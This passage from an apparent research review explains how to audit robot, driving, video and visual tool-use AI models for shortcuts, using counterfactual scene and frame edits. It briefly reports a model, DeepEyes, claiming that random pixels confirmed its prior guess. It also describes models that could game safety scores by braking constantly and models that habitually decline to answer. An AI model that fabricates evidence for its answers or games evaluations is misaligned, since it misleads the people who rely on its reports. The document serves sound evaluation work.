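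The 20% success rate is 4 successes in 20 trials, 10 for each swapped pairing, so the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%. The shortcut score is better evidence than the success rate, because only a policy using the shortcut would be expected to pick up the other bag. In a similar experiment, one fruit always appeared with a yellow tablecloth and the left camera, and another with a bare table and the right camera. The shortcut score was 0.8, but the design can't show whether the policy was using the tablecloth or the camera.

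### LIBERO and the withheld instruction

Researchers mostly test such policies on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as putting a named object in a basket. It has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the standard test runs 50 episodes per task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so every test scene is a familiar scene in the sense used for video datasets.

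Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how much of LIBERO a policy can complete without being told what to do. They trained one policy normally and another on camera images alone:

| Suite | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task, so a policy can infer the instruction from the scene. In Goal, several tasks share a scene, so the instruction might be to put the same bowl in the drawer or on the stove. A policy that always carried out the same one of ten equally common tasks would succeed 10% of the time, almost exactly the image-only policy's success rate.

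This is the blind baseline in reverse: the auditor withholds the text to find out whether the images give the task away. Lian and colleagues express the limit as

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where v is the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left side is the information that instruction and action share once the scene is known, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains for someone who has seen the scene. With ten equally likely tasks in a scene, that uncertainty is 3.3 bits. With one task per scene it is zero, so training gives the policy no reason to learn what the words mean.

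The image-only score shows that the test permits a shortcut, but that policy never received instructions, so its score can't show whether an ordinary policy ignores them. To find out, the auditor has to blank out the instructions given to a policy that has already been trained with them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIBERO-Plus* with OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model. Its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on Long. The lack of a significant drop on Goal is puzzling, because a policy can't know which of that suite's tasks to do without an instruction. An auditor should rerun the test on Goal before relying on this result.

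Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, found much larger drops for two other policies. Averaged over LIBERO, π0 fell from 94% to 25% without an instruction, and its successor π0.5 fell from 95% to 50%. These drops don't show that the two policies understand their instructions. The policy that never received any instructions averaged 71% over the four suites, so the images contain enough information for a much higher score than either achieved without one. Some of the drop probably occurs because a blank instruction is an unfamiliar input, like a grey box over a person. A better test gives the policy a normal instruction for a different task.

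### Changing the task or moving the object

Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the policies tended to fetch the original object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same tendency and describes the objects from a scene's training task as strong attractors that draw policies back to the familiar behaviour.

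Zhou and colleagues altered the scene as well. When they took the salad dressing away, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there, it grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, it fetched the salad dressing as usual. These are individual examples, but their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, systematically varies the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO scored close to zero when the objects' positions or the task changed.

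LIBERO-Plus covers more kinds of change, in 10,030 altered tasks. These are success rates from the study that Fei and colleagues ran before assembling the final benchmark:

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Background texture | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
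| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |

Changing the background affects OpenVLA-OFT least, although background is the main suspected shortcut in action recognition. Moving the camera or the arm causes the big drops, but these don't prove a shortcut. A policy has to convert positions in an image into movements, and moving the camera changes that conversion, so a policy could locate the right object and still miss it. The layout row combines two changes that are more informative separately. Adding objects hardly affected several policies, including π0, but moving the target lowered their success a lot, which suggests that they had learned where the target usually is.

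Testing one change at a time also underestimates how much success drops when several changes occur together. If one change cuts success to 60% of its normal level and another cuts it to 80%, the two together would cut it to 48% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes and found that success was consistently lower than independence predicts.

The newest results come from November 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran six policies on both benchmarks. Four of them are shown here, with the LIBERO-PRO scores averaged over three suites:

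| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | LIBERO-PRO, new task | LIBERO-Plus, layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 72.6% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% | 85.8% |

Two tests that move objects give very different results for π0.5, 31.7% and 85.8%, probably in part because they move the objects different distances. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues moved the target and left its old place empty. π0.5 went to the target in every episode when the target had moved less than 20 cm, in 55% of episodes at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond that. An auditor who shifts a cup by 10 cm could conclude that the policy tracks the cup, when it is only correcting a learned movement near the end.

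Published scores for the same policy can also disagree. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which π0.5 averaged 0.75% success on new tasks across four suites. The 29.6% in the table is an average over three suites. If π0.5 failed every episode of the fourth, its average would still be about 22%, so the extra suite can't explain the gap. An auditor should rerun the test on the exact policy under audit instead of copying a published figure.

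Tang and colleagues also show that a robot doesn't have to fail this way. They trained a general vision-language model by trial and error in LIBERO, without demonstrations, to reason in text before each move. It succeeds less often than π0.5 on unaltered LIBERO, at 74.4%, but still reaches 57.5% when objects swap places and 57.4% on new tasks. They suggest that imitation explains the difference. That fits the other results, since a policy trained without demonstrations has no recorded movements to replay. But their model also differs from π0.5 in size and in how it produces movements, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

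### When the instruction overrides the scene

Zhang and colleagues found that some robots respond to an instruction by moving to a remembered place, whatever the cameras show. Other evidence so far suggests nearly the opposite, that robots look at the scene and ignore the instruction.

Swapping objects can't separate the two. Suppose the soup always stood on the left in training. If the auditor moves it and asks for soup, a policy that repeats the scene's usual task reaches left, and so does one that has linked the word "soup" to the left. Asking for another object in the unchanged scene does separate them. Say the scene's usual task is to fetch the soup from the left. Butter is also there, at the back, but in the scene where the policy learned to fetch butter, it stood on the right. The auditor asks for the butter:

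| Where the arm goes | What the policy relied on |
|---|---|
| Left, to the soup | The scene |
| Right, where butter stood in training | The instruction |
| Back, to the butter | The instruction and the current image |

On five such combinations, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the place associated with the scene. π0 and a variant of it went to the place associated with the instruction, as did π0.5 in most episodes.

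A policy can learn a scene shortcut, inferring the task from the scene alone, when each scene in the training data goes with one task. It can learn an instruction shortcut, associating each phrase with a location, when each named object is always in the same place. LIBERO's Object suite meets both conditions, and some policies learned the first shortcut while others learned the second. The Goal suite puts several tasks in one scene, so a policy has to use the instruction, but it can still learn the instruction shortcut if the objects keep their places.

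An auditor also can't tell from the choice of model which shortcut a policy has learned. On LIBERO, π0 used the instruction to choose which remembered place to move to, but on the real robot arm used by Xing and colleagues, it followed the camera view and ignored the instruction. The auditor therefore has to repeat both tests each time a developer trains a policy on new demonstrations.

With access to the weights, Zhang and colleagues could also examine why π0.5 went to the wrong place. The instruction can affect its movements by two routes. The image features can absorb the object's name, and the part of the model that produces the movement then reads those features. That part can also read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 episodes in which the target had moved:

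| Route blocked | Episodes in which the arm went to the moved target |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

π0.5 was therefore using the image to some extent, and the direct route was pulling it back to the old place. In the original scenes, it still went to the right object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so nothing in the standard test would have revealed the conflict. For π0, neither block produced any movement to the moved target, which suggests that it could no longer locate a named object. This is the distinction between a prior override and an encoding failure again, in robots whose behaviour looks much the same from outside.

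Maps of a model's attention can mislead an auditor. In π0.5, the object's name drew 6.4 times as much attention to the moved object as to the average part of the image. An auditor reading that map would conclude that the policy had found the target, even though the arm was moving to the wrong place.

### Driving models

A car's own speed can act as a shortcut much like the brake light. A car doing 50 km/h will usually be doing about 50 a second later, so a model can predict the next stretch of a recorded drive without using the camera images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models given only motion data do surprisingly well on open-loop driving benchmarks. Planning models also gave nearly the same output when researchers badly corrupted the camera images, but reacted strongly to a change in the recorded speed. A driving model has good reason to use speed,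 since stopping distance depends on it, but it can't detect a pedestrian from speed alone.

To test for this, an auditor can keep the motion data fixed and change the images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests models that output a reason before a path. It edits the camera images to remove the object given as the reason, runs the model again, and compares the resulting shift in the path with the shift when the cameras are blank. If removing a pedestrian shifts the path by 0.5 metres and blanking the cameras shifts it by 2 metres, the pedestrian accounts for a quarter of the model's visual sensitivity. A small shift isn't always a fault, because a red light might require the car to stop anyway. Since these models can produce a different path each time, the auditor should also run the unedited images twice and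 measure the shift between runs.

*Instructions Before Actions* (2026) applies the changed-instruction test to driving. It freezes the camera frames and motion history 15, 5 and 0 metres before an intersection's stop line and prompts the model with each legal manoeuvre in turn, then with no instruction. The run without an instruction shows the model's default behaviour. If the model goes straight in 70% of cases without an instruction, then going straight 75% of the time when told to shows very little instruction-following. Another condition imitates a parked car by repeating the current frame and setting the motion history to stationary. As the paper acknowledges, this changes both the images and the motion data, so it can't isolate the effect of motion.

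These tests examine one decision at a time, whereas closed-loop driving tests run whole episodes in a simulator. A model could earn a good safety score in those episodes by braking all the time, so *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores pedestrian collisions but also requires the car to keep at least 90% of its earlier progress in paired control episodes. Counting refusals on complete clips similarly exposes a video-language model that habitually declines to answer.

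### What replaces a right answer

Completing a task, the equivalent of giving a right answer, requires both finding the right object and handling it, so the success rate doesn't separate the two. When objects swapped places in LIBERO's Spatial suite, SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.8% of episodes and completed the task in none. Judged by success alone, the policy would appear to rely entirely on a shortcut.

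Zhang and colleagues therefore record where the gripper first closes or, for tasks without grasping, what the arm touches first. Like the count of answers that name the background's action, this record shows which mistake the policy made. Before testing, the auditor should write down the correct place, the place each suspected shortcut would lead the arm to, and how to count episodes in which the arm touches nothing. These places must all differ. In two of the five swap tests, the target's new position was also the training place of another task, so an arm could reach the target by following a shortcut. Leaving out those cases reduced the count for π0.5 from 42 to 29.

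First contact is also an incomplete measure. For targets moved 20 to 30 cm, π0.5 completed slightly more episodes (57.5%) than it began correctly (55%), so it sometimes recovered from a wrong first move. If a robot is fetching a cup, a mistake it recovers from only wastes a few seconds. If it hands out medicine or works next to people, a wrong first contact may itself cause harm. The written claim should therefore specify whether it rests on first contact or on task completion.

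### Altering a scene for a whole episode

An auditor can't edit an agent's video in advance, because the frames depend on what the agent does. Removing a pedestrian from recorded footage tests only a driving model's next decision. If the car then brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the footage no longer matches the car's position.

In a simulator, the auditor edits the scene instead of the frames. Fei and colleagues move or add objects by editing the task description file, and change textures and lights by editing the scene description file. The simulator draws every frame from the edited scene, with correct shadows and from whatever angle the arm moves to, so there are no masks or pasted edges that could confound the test.

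A test that alters the images has to alter them for every camera. In one experiment, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes when only the camera that views the whole scene was blacked out, because they could use the small camera on the robot's wrist. When both cameras were blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

The altered task must also remain possible, because failing to reach a bottle behind a cabinet isn't evidence of a shortcut. The auditor can check that each altered task is possible by having a person, or a program that knows the object's true position, complete it once. Moving an irrelevant object by the same distance is a useful control, since a policy that fails there too is probably just fragile.

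On a real robot, the auditor has to move the objects or change the tablecloth by hand. Alternating original and altered trials matters because if all the altered trials take place in the afternoon, the light differs as well.

### How many episodes

Two runs from the same starting point can end differently, because many policies use random numbers to generate their movements and small differences grow over an episode. Paired runs are therefore less closely matched than paired video clips. The auditor should start the original and altered versions from the same positions, and also run the original version twice. If 5% of the results change between the two original runs, a 5% change after an alteration is little evidence that the alteration had an effect.

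For separate sets of episodes, the approximate number needed in each condition is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. A fall from 60% to 20% needs about 20 episodes per condition, and a fall from 95% to 85% needs about 137. Real-robot studies of 20 or 30 trials can therefore detect a severe shortcut but will often miss a moderate one. The best model of Tang and colleagues succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real robot, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 75%.

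Simulated episodes are easy to run, but auditors learn less from each one when the episodes repeat the same few tasks. With objects swapped in the Object suite, π0.5 went to the right object in 22% of 500 episodes. It did so in 21 of 50 episodes with the alphabet soup and none of 50 with the milk. A hundred more episodes with the milk would not show how π0.5 handles an object that wasn't tested. Auditors would do better to add more objects and rooms and report the results for each.

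### What simulation leaves out

Simulated tests seem to predict the direction of a shortcut's effect on a real robot. Xing and colleagues found that breaking a pairing from the training data made policies do the wrong task, both in simulation and on a real robot. The size of the effect is less certain because their real trials involved few objects and two camera positions. They call for longer studies in real settings to look for shortcuts no one has foreseen.

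A simulator contains only the cues its builders put into it. If a developer recorded all the "clear the table" demonstrations after lunch, the policy may have linked low sunlight to clearing tables, and a simulator with fixed lighting will never trigger that shortcut. The table of counts from the training data is the best guide to which cues to include. Without access to those data, the auditor should film the robot's intended workplace at different times of day and build whatever varies into the simulator.

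A simulated scene can also stay still while a model reasons. The model that Tang and colleagues trained takes about 4.3 seconds to reason before each move, even on very fast hardware, and the arm comes to rest between moves. In a room with people, the scene can change during that time, so a robot that reaches for the place where a cup used to be may be acting on an outdated image rather than a shortcut. To tell these apart, the auditor can repeat the failed trial with everything in the room held still.

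## Testing agents that choose what to look at

Some agents act only to get a better view. Suppose a care home asks an agent whether a resident fell during the night. The agent might skim an eight-hour recording at one frame a minute, pick a few minutes that look unusual, extract every frame from those minutes and then answer. Other agents enlarge part of a photograph or open one section of a scanned form.

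An agent may settle on its answer before it looks, so the log of such a search doesn't prove that it used what it found. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called DeepEyes that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. It wrote that rubber was a common choice and zoomed in to confirm this. The researchers sent back random coloured pixels instead of the close-up. DeepEyes wrote that the glove had a smooth, pliable texture and answered "rubber".

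### Interfering with the tool at three levels

Wang and colleagues tested six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. These models receive the whole image at the start, so a right answer after a close-up can come about in several ways. The close-up may have shown the answer, or the model may have known it from the whole image. The act of zooming in may also make the model more confident in its first guess, whatever the close-up contains. To separate these, the researchers intervened at three levels:

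1. **Tool use:** Run the model with its tool, then again with a prompt that doesn't offer one, and compare the accuracy.
2. **Every returned image:** Let the model use the tool, but replace each close-up with a crop of the same shape from a random part of the image. The model can react, for example by trying again.
3. **One returned image:** Keep everything up to and including one request fixed, return either the real crop or a random one, and compare how strongly the model then favours the right answer.

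These are results for four of the models on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about fine detail in images:

| Model | With tool | Without tool | Every crop random | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
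| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |

DeepEyes zoomed in about once per question, and its score varied by only half a point, or one question, whether it received the right part of the image, the wrong part or no close-up. Thyme's scores look similar for another reason. It used its tool on at most about one question in ten, so random crops could do little to lower its score. An auditor should therefore make the second comparison only on questions where the model called the tool.

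### Why the large drop is partly a missing answer

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 61 points when every crop was random, but that drop may partly reflect the limit on calls, not just reliance on its close-ups. The model often requested another crop when the one it received didn't show what it had requested. The researchers allowed 12 calls per question and marked a run wrong if it ended without an answer. With random crops, 59% of runs reached that limit.

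They therefore added a control in which, once the model reached the call limit, they told it that it had no calls left and must answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, still 18.1 points below the score with real crops.

Comparing this with the model's score of 84.2% without a tool gives a rough breakdown of the 61 points. About 43 come from runs that ended without an answer. Another 7 are what the model would lose if the random crops were merely useless. The remaining 11 may be because the wrong crops also confused the model. These figures are estimates because repeated runs with random crops scored from 28.8% to 36.1%.

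With a faulty close-up tool, Mini-o3 scored only 36.6% even when forced to answer, compared with 82.3% when it had no close-ups. Most of that drop reflects how badly it copes with a faulty tool, so it doesn't measure how much a working tool helps.

The score also depends on the replacement image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with plain black close-ups, about twice its score with random crops. In one of the runs with black images, its output described the image as a technical problem and gave an answer based on the original photograph. An auditor who used only black images would underestimate how much a plausible but wrong close-up lowers the model's accuracy.

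### Visual Evidence Gain

The third level measures the contribution of a single close-up. At a given point in a run, let g be the probability the model assigns to the right option minus the probability it assigns to the strongest wrong one. It ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers measure it before the request, after the real crop and after a random crop. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

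Suppose that before zooming in, the model gives "rubber", the right answer, a probability of 50% and "leather" 30%, so g is 0.20. After the real close-up, the probabilities are 80% and 10%, so g is 0.70. After a random crop, they are 60% and 25%, so g is 0.35. The close-up raised g by 0.50 and the random crop raised it by 0.15, so the VEG is the difference, 0.35.

On V\*, a real close-up raised g by an average of 0.41 for DeepEyes and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Random crops still raised g by 0.36 for DeepEyes, but by almost nothing for Qwen3-VL-8B. The average VEG, which is the difference between the two gains, was therefore 0.05 for DeepEyes and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Nearly nine tenths of DeepEyes's apparent benefit came from requesting a close-up, regardless of what the image showed.

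A VEG near zero doesn't always indicate a shortcut. If g is already 0.98, no close-up can raise it much. Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when g was above 0.95. Those calls had an average VEG of about zero, while the rest averaged 0.55. The calls above 0.95 wasted computing time, but they don't show that the model ignores the close-ups it requests. DeepEyes averaged only 0.10 even when g wasn't already high.

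A negative VEG means the real crops pushed the model away from the right answer. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged −0.20 on the questions it got wrong, so it was using the crops but either misreading them or looking in the wrong place.

Wang and colleagues also sort whole runs into groups and report that a "calibrated" minority, 21% of runs for Qwen3-VL-8B, produces most of the accuracy gained from tools. This follows partly from the definitions, because a run counts as calibrated only if the model wasn't already sure of the right answer and at least one close-up moved it towards that answer. A run whose only close-up pushed the model towards a wrong answer is classed as "calling without looking", even though the close-up had an effect. For an audit, it would be better to count the calls that helped, hurt and made no difference, and to list separately those made when the model was already sure.

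For the first two levels, an auditor only needs to control what the tool returns. VEG also requires the model's probabilities, which closed models such as OpenAI's o3 don't provide. An auditor who can restart a run from a fixed point could instead rerun it from there many times with each crop and compare how often the final answer is right.

### Planning or a fixed reading habit

An agent that uses everything it sees can still choose where to look by habit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing What to Observe*, give the example of a form with two price tables and a routing field that says which table applies. The agent can read only a limited number of regions. Suppose the answer is one of two equally likely values. These are the best expected accuracies after each first choice:

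| Reads left | Routing field first | A price table first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |

With two reads, the agent should read the routing field and then the right table. With one read, reading the routing field is useless because the agent then never sees a price. A table picked at random is the right one half the time, and the agent can guess the rest of the time, so its expected accuracy is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

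With two reads, the best choice is to open the routing field first, so a test with two reads can't distinguish an agent that always does this from one that plans. The budget-paired audit therefore presents the same form twice and changes only the number of reads left. An agent that plans should switch from the routing field to a table.

None of the five open models made the correct switch in any of its 40 pairs. Two of them, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-8B, chose the routing field every time. On the other decisions in the test, where the choice mattered less, all five lost less than 1 point of expected accuracy, so an overall average would have hidden their failure to switch.

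This part of the study described the forms in text, and the models had to choose without reasoning first, so the results show a failure to plan under those conditions but are weak evidence about vision. GPT-5 mini, tested under a separate protocol, switched correctly in 48 of 48 pairs. GPT-4.1 did so in 44 of 48 when it received only a text map of the form, and in none when it also received the image. An auditor should run the test with the same inputs the deployed agent will have.

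An agent can choose well at first and poorly later. In a longer task with three reads, three of the open models lost less than 1 point of expected accuracy on the first read but 22 to 27 points on the next two.

Liu and colleagues also used 30 real scanned forms. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 21 correctly when it chose two regions to enlarge and 25 when it received the whole form. Giving it the whole form also took half as many input tokens. With 30 forms the difference could be chance, but it shows why auditors need to compare an agent with a model that receives the whole input at once.

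### What agents achieve on Video-Index

For video, Song and colleagues compared agents on Video-Index, their set of 840 hard questions. The agents could extract, enlarge and tile frames with ordinary software. The last row repeats Claude Opus 5's scores without tools, for comparison.

| System | With video | Without video | Videos under 30 seconds | Videos over 10 minutes | Images produced per question (median) |
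|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, agent | 79.3% | 18.7% | 88.7% | 67.1% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, agent | 71.5% | 20.7% | 84.4% | 50.9% | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5, agent | 70.6% | 24.9% | 86.2% | 46.6% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% | | | |

The two Opus rows resemble the first level of the audit of crop-and-zoom models. The overall scores differ by 13.8 points, and the researchers report a gain of 19.8 points on matched questions. But the fixed version received at most one frame a second, shrunk to 224 pixels on the short side, while the agent could extract two a second and enlarge details. Some of the gain may come from sharper and more frequent images rather than better choices. Giving the model the same number of frames as the agent used, at the same resolution but from random moments, would separate the effect of the choices from the effect of the images.

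The low scores without video don't show which frames mattered, because Song and colleagues didn't alter the frames that the tools returned. The logs don't show this either, since any two of the three agents gave the same answer to about four in five questions but used the same sampling strategy on fewer than half.

Accuracy was also lower on questions that involved more searching. Claude Fable 5.1 got 85% right on the questions where it produced the fewest images and 52% where it produced the most. Harder questions probably lead to longer searches, so this doesn't show that the extra images lowered accuracy.

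### Altering the frames a video agent retrieves

Video agents vary in how they search. LongVT, one of the agents Wu and colleagues describe, first surveys the whole video, then picks an interval and samples it more densely. When it also has subtitles, the agent in *VideoSeek* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) views about 1/300 as many frames as the next-best agent on LVBench, a benchmark of long videos. A version with subtitles and no frames would be an essential baseline for such an agent.

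In *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026), the agent starts with only a question and the location of the video file, so removing all of its tools gives a blind baseline. Removing the tool from a crop-and-zoom model does not, because the model still has the whole image. The part of the agent that plans the search may never receive any frames. *LAVE* (2026) notes that tools usually reduce the selected frames to a short text before passing them on. Auditors can test the planner alone by altering this text, since altering the frames also tests the model that describes them.

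AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, altered the frames. Their method, CARVE, works on a finished search:

1. Record the agent's answer and the frames it retrieved.
2. Scramble those frames so that their content is unrecognisable, have the agent describe them again and answer again.
3. Do the same with the frames intact.
4. Compare how often the answer changes in each case.

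Because the search isn't repeated, the agent can't use up its calls looking for better frames. On 1,258 LVBench questions, one agent changed its answer 63.9% of the time with scrambled frames. It changed its answer 34.6% of the time even with intact frames, so only the difference, about 29 points, is due to the scrambling.

That average was stable over three sets of runs, but the result for a single question is not. With three replays of each kind and the average rates above, the standard error is

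√[(0.64 × 0.36 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 3] ≈ 0.39

or 39 points, more than the effect itself. Ten replays would still leave 21. CARVE can show that an agent depends on its frames in general, but a few replays can't certify one answer about one resident.

The agent also gave 293 of its 568 correct answers after searches that retrieved nothing from the interval annotators had marked as containing the answer. Scrambling the frames changed these answers too, 32.5 percentage points more often than replaying them intact, so the agent was often using frames from outside that interval. Those frames may have shown the answer equally well, or they may have contained a recurring scene or object that merely suggested it. Someone has to watch a sample of them to tell which.

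*VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same problem in two ways. The first checks whether any retrieved interval has an overlap score of at least 0.05 with the marked one. A 200-second clip that contains a marked 10-second fall passes this check, but a 2-second clip from a marked minute fails, even if it shows the decisive moment. The second has a language model read the log and judge whether the retrieved material supports the answer.

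For two agents on LVBench, overlap stopped improving after the first few steps, while the share of supported answers kept falling as searches got longer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that long, cluttered logs cause agents to guess. They may be right, but they grouped runs by length, so harder questions could also explain the pattern. Running the same questions with different step limits would be a better test.

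### Adapting the two audits to video

Wang and colleagues tested only cropping and zooming, and they don't claim that their results hold for choosing frames. They suggest adapting the method by replacing a chosen frame with an irrelevant one or one from another time. The auditor could stop the care-home agent just after it requests the footage from 3:10 to 3:12, then return either those two minutes or two minutes from another part of the same night. The replacement needs the requested timestamps, and the auditor should cover any visible clock, since it would reveal the swap.

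Liu and colleagues didn't test video agents either. Their method should suit an agent like the one in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, which keeps track of its remaining budget. Suppose a motion log shows whether something happened in the bedroom or the bathroom, and each room has its own recording. The agent should read the log first if it has two steps left, but go straight to a recording if it has only one.

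Neither audit would catch an agent that always searches the same part of the night. To test for that, the auditor can insert the same fall at different times in otherwise uneventful recordings and note where the agent looks. If it finds the fall at 11 p.m. but misses it at 4 a.m., the problem is in how it searches, and improving how it interprets frames won't fix it.

### Agents that operate a computer

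A computer-use agent reads a screen, then clicks or types, which changes what it sees next. None of the audits above included such an agent. GUI-World, one of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues checked, contains questions about screen recordings, but the model doesn't operate anything. Many answers can also be inferred from the text of the questions. A text-only model scored 81%, compared with 92% for a model given 32 frames and 25% for guessing. A high score would therefore be very weak evidence that an agent reads the screen before it clicks.

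An auditor can use the same method as for simulated robots and edit the environment, in this case a private copy of the website. Suppose an agent handles refund requests and should refuse if the order page shows that the customer has already been refunded. The auditor runs the agent up to that page and shows it two versions that differ only in the refund status. As a control, a third version changes something irrelevant, such as the delivery address. If the agent clicks "refund" on all three, it is following a routine instead of checking the refund status on the page.

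Some agents receive a page's underlying text as well as a screenshot. The auditor should normally change both so that they agree. Changing only one shows which one the agent relies on, and this matters when the status appears only in an image, such as a scanned receipt.

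## Repairing a shortcut and testing again

Suppose an audit finds that a fall detector relies on the crash mat in its training laboratory. The developer edits the mat out of the training clips, retrains the detector and shows that it no longer reacts to mats. But the laboratory's curtain still appears in every clip of a fall, and it predicts the label as well as the mat did. The repaired detector may now rely on the curtain, and repeating the mat test won't reveal this.

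A repair can also reduce accuracy, because some of the context it removes may have been useful. A repaired model therefore needs a new audit, as any retrained model does.

### Mixing still frames into the training videos

Several repairs for action recognition break the link between action and background. During training, ActorCutMix and FAME cut out the person or the moving region and paste it onto another background. The pasted region includes the person's clothing and equipment, so those cues still predict the action.

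StillMix, the method that Li and colleagues designed to reduce static bias, doesn't cut anything out:

1. Train a network to name the action from one frame. It receives no movement, so it has to learn static cues.
2. Run this network on the training frames and keep the ones it labels most confidently.
3. Blend one of those frames into a training clip of any action, and keep the clip's original label.

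If xₜ is frame t of the clip and z is the still frame, the new frame is

x̃ₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)z

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once per clip. A still of someone in a swimsuit now turns up faintly in clips of archery and cycling, so the swimsuit becomes a poor guide to the label. Nobody has to identify the swimsuit as the problem first.

These are the results for Swin-T on Kinetics-400. The middle columns use the altered clips from SCUBA and SCUFO, and the last uses ARAS, the real footage of actions in unusual places:

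| Training | Ordinary clips | Unrelated background | Frozen | Right moving, wrong frozen | Unusual places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 28.6% | 61.2% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 30.0% | 60.4% |
| StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 39.4% | 62.5% |

FAME gains 7 points on unrelated backgrounds, more than any other method. About 3 of those points come from clips that the model also gets right when they are frozen, which suggests that it partly swapped one static cue for another. This doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy, which differs by at most 0.2 points across the four versions.

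The same repair can even make results worse on other data. When Li and colleagues trained Swin-T on UCF101 with FAME, its accuracy fell slightly on clips with unrelated backgrounds. On clips that also contained a still cut-out of someone from another action, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 28.2%.

StillMix's low frozen score probably overstates its success. It trains the model on still images that have nothing to do with the label, and the frozen test clips are also still images, so the model may have learned to ignore motionless pictures but continue to use a moving person's clothes. On real clips in unusual places, StillMix gained only 2.3 points, in a single training run. It would also be a risky repair for a detector that must find people already lying motionless on the floor.

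### Removing the background from the input

Zhou and colleagues tried changing what the model receives. They trained versions of Slow-Only on 50 actions and tested them on ordinary clips, on HAT's clips with swapped backgrounds, and on the mimed clips from *Mimetics*:

| Input and training | Ordinary clips | Swapped: person's action | Swapped: background's action | Mimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
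| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Both, merged | 51.5% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Both, learned weighting | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Whole frame, extra swapped clips in training | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Both, merged, extra swapped clips | 43.0% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Both, learned weighting, extra swapped clips | 23.9% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

With only the person as input, the model predicts the background's action in 2.1% of swapped clips, about the rate expected from random guessing among 50 labels. This eliminates the background bias but also reduces accuracy on ordinary clips by more than half.

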